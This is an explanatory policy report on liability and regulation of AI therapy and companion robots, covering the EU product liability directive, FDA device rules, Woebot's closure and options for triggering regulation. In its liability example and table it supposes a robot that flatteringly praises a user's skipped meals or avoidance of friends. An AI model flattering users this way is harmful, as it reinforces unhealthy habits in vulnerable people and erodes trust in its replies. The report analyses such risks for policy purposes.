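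Suppose a man tells his robot that he is skipping meals, the robot praises him for weeks, and a doctor then diagnoses an eating disorder. If his claim is plausible, he can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. The court must presume that the robot was defective if the company withholds that evidence or has broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. It must also presume that the defect caused the harm if that kind of harm typically goes with that kind of defect. If the technology makes the defect or its link to the harm excessively difficult to prove, he may only have to show that it is likely. The company can challenge all these presumptions, but they could help him a lot, because it is hard to prove why a language model gave a particular reply.

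The man could also sue the language model's developer, since the directive covers the makers of defective components. The developer could escape liability by proving that the defect came from the robot's design or from the robot company's instructions to the developer. For example, it could blame the robot's design if the robot company had written a prompt telling the model to praise whatever users said.

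The robot company would still be liable to the user and could not disclaim that liability in its terms of service. If the company is based outside the EU, the user can sue the importer instead.

A company also remains responsible for defects that arise after the sale because of its software updates, or because it didn't provide updates needed for safety, as long as it is able to supply them. If the company has gone bankrupt, member states may compensate the victim through a national scheme, but the directive doesn't require them to set one up.

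A developer's most useful defence may be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A company might argue this about users' dependence on a robot, because no long trial has measured it. The argument will weaken as researchers publish more warnings. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Finland's draft law doesn't include this defence, while Germany and several other states keep it.

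### How far states have got

Each member state has to put the directive into its own law by December 9, 2026, and many seem likely to be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) gives the position in late summer:

| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Finished | 3 (Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania) |
| Draft law | 12 |
| First steps | 7 |
| No known progress | 5 (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain) |

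Germany's parliament passed a new product liability law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that it will cover apps and AI systems from December 9. If a state misses the directive's deadline, an injured user there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company and has to use the existing national law.

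National laws may also differ on psychological harm. Freeman and colleagues note that the Dutch draft doesn't expressly require such harm to be medically recognized. This omission could help people with milder harm, although the directive generally forbids states from offering more protection than it does.

CMS's *Transposition Time* says Northern Ireland must implement the directive too. Great Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which also makes companies liable without proof of carelessness and covers harm to a person's mental condition, but lacks the directive's new presumptions.

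### Liability in the United States

American product liability depends mostly on state law, but FDA authorisation can sometimes protect a company from claims. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen warned the FDA's committee that companies might use authorisation to defend themselves against claims by people their devices had harmed. This defence is most likely to work for devices with premarket approval, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that such approval blocks many claims under state law. A therapy robot would more likely use the 510(k) or De Novo route. Clearance through 510(k) usually gives much less protection, and a wellness product has no authorisation to rely on.

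The committee also discussed whether the developer or the clinic should pay for harm. Nicholas Jacobson of the Therabot team said that developers should be mainly responsible when their tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said that in practice the organisations that deploy these tools usually bear the liability. A clinic that lends patients a robot should therefore get the developer to agree in writing to cover claims caused by the robot's replies.

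## What are the arguments for and against regulating these robots as medical devices?

A lawsuit can compensate someone only after a robot has harmed them. Device regulation tries to prevent the harm, and for higher-risk products it also makes the company show that the product works, which few other laws do. The drawback is that some companies can't afford to provide that proof. People who have weighed these effects have proposed, or come close to proposing, four policies:

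- treat every robot that does something like therapy as a medical device
- keep the present test, which depends on the purpose the maker gives the robot
- require basic checks and an outside audit for all robots used in health and care
- license the robot's conduct, much as states license clinicians

Few of these people had robots in mind. Much of the recent argument is about the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices. The agency received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies, as Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

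### Treating everything like therapy as a device

The American Psychiatric Association (2025) comes close to this position. It told the FDA that oversight of AI devices is fragmented and often inconsistent, and that many generative AI tools fall outside the agency's reach and may be sold as wellness products. In a letter the month before, it had asked for audit trails and for monitoring after sale, as is done for drugs. It did not ask the FDA to regulate every coaching robot, but if companies can avoid the rules by calling their products wellness products, the obvious remedy is to regulate the products by what they do.

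The best argument for this is that a woman having a panic attack needs the same competence from a robot whatever its box says.

One argument against regulation is that "like therapy" has no clear limit. Pepper's gratitude exercises resemble therapy, but so does a sympathetic conversation. Nor has anyone shown that Pepper's 150 scripted lines are dangerous. Supporters could reply that harmless robots would go into the lowest class, where the duties are light. That would keep costs down, but makers can usually certify devices in that class themselves, so the mildest products would gain a medical label without an independent check.

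### Keeping the purpose test

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, represents device makers, developers of AI models and healthcare systems. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it asks the FDA to decide whether each software function meets the legal definition of a device before assessing its risk, and to respect the exclusions that Congress created. It argues that neither the use of generative AI nor the presence of safeguards should determine whether a function is a device. If the FDA agreed about safeguards, the maker of a gratitude robot could have it listen for suicidal remarks without fear that this feature alone would turn the robot into a device.

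A test based on purpose is also predictable for companies, and a regulator can apply it by checking the packaging, manual and adverts, without reading anyone's private conversations.

The Chamber also warns the FDA against sharp category lines, because manufacturers may design their products around the boundaries instead of the actual risk. This is a good argument, but it also counts against the purpose test. The Chamber wants duties to rise gradually with risk, yet it would first apply the legal definition, which is one of the sharpest lines in the system. If a company changes its claim from "reduce anxiety symptoms" to "feel less stressed", its duties can shrink from running a clinical trial to almost nothing for the same robot.

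The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also objects to the idea that a product is riskier simply because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends changing a medication immediately, and argues that risk depends on how an output leads to clinical action, including who reviews it first. That seems right, but when a robot treats someone alone at home, nobody reviews what it says, so by the Chamber's own reasoning that robot would be near the top of the risk scale.

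Even people who accept the purpose test may want a clearer version. Mondaq reports that experts at the FDA's November 2025 meeting called for a better way to distinguish medical devices from wellness products. They also called for a distinction between products sold directly to consumers and those a clinician prescribes and oversees. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for oversight that depends on risk, which supporters of almost any of the four policies could accept.

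### Auditing all health and care robots

Ebers wants outside auditors to check robots and AI used in healthcare, even those their makers call non-medical. The audits would verify the makers' claims and ensure that the systems are safe and effective. He also wants technical standards for how robots interact with people, training for medical staff, and a right for patients to claim compensation. He points out that the EU's AI Act gives patients little more than a right to complain and a right to an explanation of some decisions.

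This would cover conversational companion robots in care homes, which European device law usually does not. Its usefulness would depend on what the auditor checks. If the auditor only verifies claims, a company that promises "someone to talk to" can pass by showing that its robot talks, but if the auditor must establish that the robot is effective, the company needs the same kind of trial that device law requires, at a similar cost.

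A compromise would be to test every robot for dangerous behaviour, and to ask for proof of benefit only where the company claims one. The safety tests could be fairly cheap. Lalwani and Salam's 80 messages from people who want approval for unhealthy habits would be a reasonable start, and a company could run them overnight. But there is no agreed pass mark yet, and an auditor would need one.

His proposal may also be too broad. The unregulated products that worry him include apps that store a user's weight or give nutrition tips, and auditing each of them would be wasteful. But it is unclear whether "used in healthcare" includes a companion robot that someone buys for their living room. The EU has limited powers over health policy, so national parliaments might have to write some of the rules, and a maker could then face different audits in different countries.

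### Licensing the robot's conduct

The "competency-based approach" in the FDA's discussion paper is a step in this direction. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, the agency might compare many devices with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician in practice. The panel would be the harder test, since a group usually catches mistakes that one clinician would miss.

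The FDA is considering only a way of assessing products that are already devices. A real licence would go further, with a board that hears complaints and can suspend a robot for bad conduct. Ebers argues that robots treating patients will need duties similar to those of health professionals, which is a reason to want such a licence. A licence would also suit a product that can talk about anything, because the board could judge whole conversations and rely less on the product's labelling.

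The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it thinks the word could imply general, human-like ability. It would rather test particular tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs more help. The evidence on chatbots supports this approach. A person who passes a psychiatry exam will almost certainly notice when a patient describes a threat to someone's life, but language models are less consistent. ChatGPT's replies to people in danger were reliably kind but often failed to name the danger. A licensing exam for robots would therefore have to cover many abilities that examiners take for granted in people.

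Suspending a robot's language model would also be more disruptive than suspending a therapist, which leaves a few dozen patients needing someone new. Every owner would lose the robot's help on the same day, as Moxie's owners nearly did. A board might therefore hesitate to suspend the model even when the evidence was strong.

It is also unclear who would issue a licence for these robots. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job and worry about confusion among regulators. States license clinicians, and Illinois already allows only humans to hold a therapy licence.

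According to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, healthcare provider groups have told the FDA that technology companies should answer for safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. That is a fair point about the language model, but less so about the patient, whom the developer has never met. A clinic that lends a robot to someone it knows is suicidal, and then doesn't check on them, has made its own mistake.

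### Woebot and the cost of authorisation

People who think device rules cost too much often point to Woebot, a text chatbot that used cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) techniques to help with anxiety and other problems. It launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017, and its maker retired the app on June 30, 2025, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). The makers of a robot that coaches people through CBT exercises would face similar choices.

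Its founder, Alison Darcy, did blame regulation. She told Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, that the closure was due to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. These were a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI, which raised another difficulty because the FDA had not explained how developers should test products that use language models. STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025) reports her broader view that AI is moving faster than the agency can regulate it. Her complaint about guidance is still partly valid. Moen notes that by late September 2026, the FDA had published no guidance on generative AI for mental health to follow up its committee's advice.

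However, the FDA did not force Woebot off the market. People had been using it without a prescription for eight years, and the Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* includes a notice that the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved the company's products for adults, adolescents or maternal health. The company could apparently offer a chatbot without authorisation, but it found getting one authorised as a treatment too expensive. It had made some progress in 2021, when the FDA gave its product for postpartum depression a Breakthrough designation, which offers closer contact with the agency and faster review but isn't authorisation.

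Darcy's account is first-hand, but founders have a reason to blame regulators when a business fails. It is also hard to separate the cost of authorisation from the difficulty of making money afterwards. Pear Therapeutics, the company behind reSET, got its products authorised but filed for bankruptcy in 2023 after struggling to get insurers to pay. Woebot is therefore good evidence that authorisation is a heavy burden for a small company, but weaker evidence that lighter rules would have saved the app.

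Darcy then kept a team of nine people to build something new, and Aguilar reports that this time they will avoid the FDA. The rules seem to have pushed these experienced developers away from products that regulators would examine. Supporters of broad regulation can reply that this happened only because the team had an unregulated market to move to. If every therapy-like product were regulated as a device, the team could not have avoided the FDA so easily, though it might have given up instead.

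Another therapy app closed that year for reasons unrelated to the cost of regulation. Joe Braidwood shut down Yara AI, which he co-founded, because he had decided it was too dangerous, as Lazzaro (2025) reports in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*. When someone in crisis reaches out, he wrote, AI is "Not just inadequate. Dangerous", according to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025). This is one founder's judgement, not a measurement of risk. But it is uncomfortable that Yara's users depended on his conscience, because a less cautious founder with the same doubts could have kept selling the app.

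Proving a medical claim probably costs more per unit for robots than for apps, because robots sell in smaller numbers. As a hypothetical example, suppose a trial and an FDA submission cost $3 million. That is $3 per user for an app with a million users, but $600 per robot for a company that sells 5,000, which would have added about 75% to the price of a $799 Moxie. A robot company might therefore drop a medical claim that an app company would keep.

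### Wider access to what?

The best argument against regulating robot coaches as medical devices is that many people can't get a therapist. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) attributes the popularity of chatbots and wellness apps partly to loneliness, a shortage of providers, and a system that discourages providers from accepting insurance. These tools are also cheap and easy to get. If regulators required a trial before a company could sell a product that leads breathing exercises, some people with the fewest alternatives would lose help that might do them a little good.

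This argument is much stronger for chatbots than for robots. Someone who can't afford therapy probably can't afford a robot either, although a library or care home could share one among many people. Device status could improve access if it led an insurer or health service to pay for the robot, as Paro's promoters say American insurers do. Insurers are unlikely to pay for a robot marketed as helping people "feel less stressed".

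Wellness status also hides information from buyers. Suppose one company runs an excellent trial and finds that its robot relieves depression, while a competitor runs no trial. The first company can't print its result on the box without making the robot a medical device. If it doesn't want to go through authorisation, both companies will print "feel less stressed", and shoppers will see no difference between the robots, which leaves little reason to pay for the trial.

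Customer reviews can show whether a robot is pleasant or keeps interrupting, but not whether it stopped a reviewer's panic attacks, because the attacks might have stopped anyway. This weakens an argument that defenders of the wellness market could make, that reviews will sort the good robots from the bad.

A medical label would help only if it meant that someone had looked at the evidence. Paro's American listing apparently doesn't mean that, and neither would a British maker's own certificate for a therapy robot. In cases like these, the label could make a weak product more persuasive than one with the same evidence that is honestly sold as a wellness product.

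Buyers would learn less even from an FDA review if the agency lowered its standard by accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for monitoring afterwards. A newly authorised therapy robot would then be closer to an experiment than buyers would assume. The agency may be less willing to make this trade than the discussion paper suggests. FDA Law Blog says that, in its writers' experience, the agency's device centre has been reluctant to do so.

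Regulators could keep the label but make companies state on the box what kind of check took place. The box could say, for example, "The FDA reviewed a trial in 300 adults with panic disorder" or "The maker certified this product itself." Most people would understand the difference.

### Does a body justify stricter rules?

American law treats a robot more strictly than an app that uses the same words, partly by accident, because Congress excluded healthy-lifestyle software from device law but not hardware with the same purpose. A difference in risk would be a better reason to treat them differently.

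People may confide more in a robot than in a chatbot, as Blossom's users did, and may find its advice more credible. But researchers haven't shown that the robot's body causes either effect. A robot can also reach people who would never open a chatbot, such as small children or people with advanced dementia, who are less able to recognise bad advice.

Attachment may be a better reason. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, has asked the FDA to ensure that chatbots are designed to prevent sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily) and parasocial relationships (one-sided emotional bonds). A chatbot for CBT homework could probably meet that standard, but a furry robot that greets its owner at the door could not, because people are paying for the bond.

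However, the most serious danger comes from what the robot says, and a bad reply to a suicidal man is about as dangerous on a phone as it is from a robot. Much stricter rules for robots than for apps would also encourage companies to remove the body and sell the same language model as an app, which could reach far more people.

It therefore makes sense to start with the same rules for the same conversation, whether or not a robot is speaking, then add tests for whatever the robot's body changes. For a talking robot, these would cover mishearing, movement and whether people trust it too much. To study trust, researchers could have a robot and an ordinary loudspeaker give the same mediocre advice in the same voice, then count how many people follow it. If the robot's listeners were much more likely to follow the advice, that would be a good argument for a higher risk class. Paro hardly uses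 words, so it should instead be compared with the plush toy that Moyle and colleagues used.

### What should bring a robot under the rules?

The four policies depend on a choice about what should trigger regulation. A regulator could look at what the maker claims, what the robot does, who it is for, or how people actually use it.

| Trigger | Would catch | Would miss | Would catch needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
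| Claims | A robot sold to treat panic disorder | A companion that its owner uses for panic attacks every night | A harmless breathing reminder for people with anxiety |
| Functions | A "wellness" robot that scores depression or leads a course of CBT | A companion that praises its owner for avoiding friends | Nearly every robot with a language model, if being able to discuss CBT counts |
| User vulnerability | A companion sold to dementia care homes | A healthy buyer who becomes depressed a year later | A robot that only tells care home residents the weather |
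| Actual use | A companion that thousands of people treat as a therapist | A new robot, or one whose maker never asks | General chatbots that some ill people confide in |

Claims are the easiest to enforce, since they are public. They are also the easiest to change.

A trigger based on functions is harder to avoid, but the regulator has to decide what counts as a function. A language model can lead a CBT exercise even if nobody at the company planned it. The regulator should probably count only what the company deliberately built, such as a depression score, a set course of exercises or a memory of symptoms. Safety features such as crisis detectors need an exception, or companies will have a reason to remove them.

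Regulators tend to consider some vulnerable groups and forget others. Ruttenberg (2026), in *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, points out that the FDA's paper doesn't mention neurodivergent users, such as autistic people. This could matter because a robot that estimates mood from faces and voices might misread someone whose expressions differ from those in its training data. Vulnerability also changes over time, and a maker can't know which of its customers will later be bereaved.

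The concern is mainly about how people use these products, which may differ from their intended purpose. Stanford HAI cites a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 24% had used language models for mental health. Yet according to the transcript of the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the committee's chair said its meeting on AI and mental health was not about widely available AI platforms. It covered products intended for diagnosis or treatment, which left out the general chatbots that many of these people were presumably using. In Shastri (2025), *People are talking to this AI startup’s cartoon panda*, the head of a startup is nervous because people use its panda as a therapist, and it was not designed to prevent suicide.

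A survey could show how people use a robot without anyone monitoring their private conversations. If a company asked 1,000 randomly chosen owners each year and 20% said they used the robot to cope with a mental health condition, the true figure would probably be within about three percentage points, provided most of them answered honestly. Regulators would have to make the survey compulsory for companies, because under the present American rule a company can be better off not knowing how people use its robot.

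It would be harsh to classify a robot as an unauthorised medical device on the day the results came in, when thousands of people might already rely on it. If the figure were high, the company could instead be required to test how the robot handles a crisis and publish its findings, while the regulator decided whether anything more was necessary.

Regulators can also combine criteria. The MHRA regulates a product as a medical device only if it has both a medical purpose and sufficient functionality. This exempts simple products, but also a companion robot that talks its owner through panic attacks. If either criterion were enough, the MHRA would regulate that robot, along with many talking toys.
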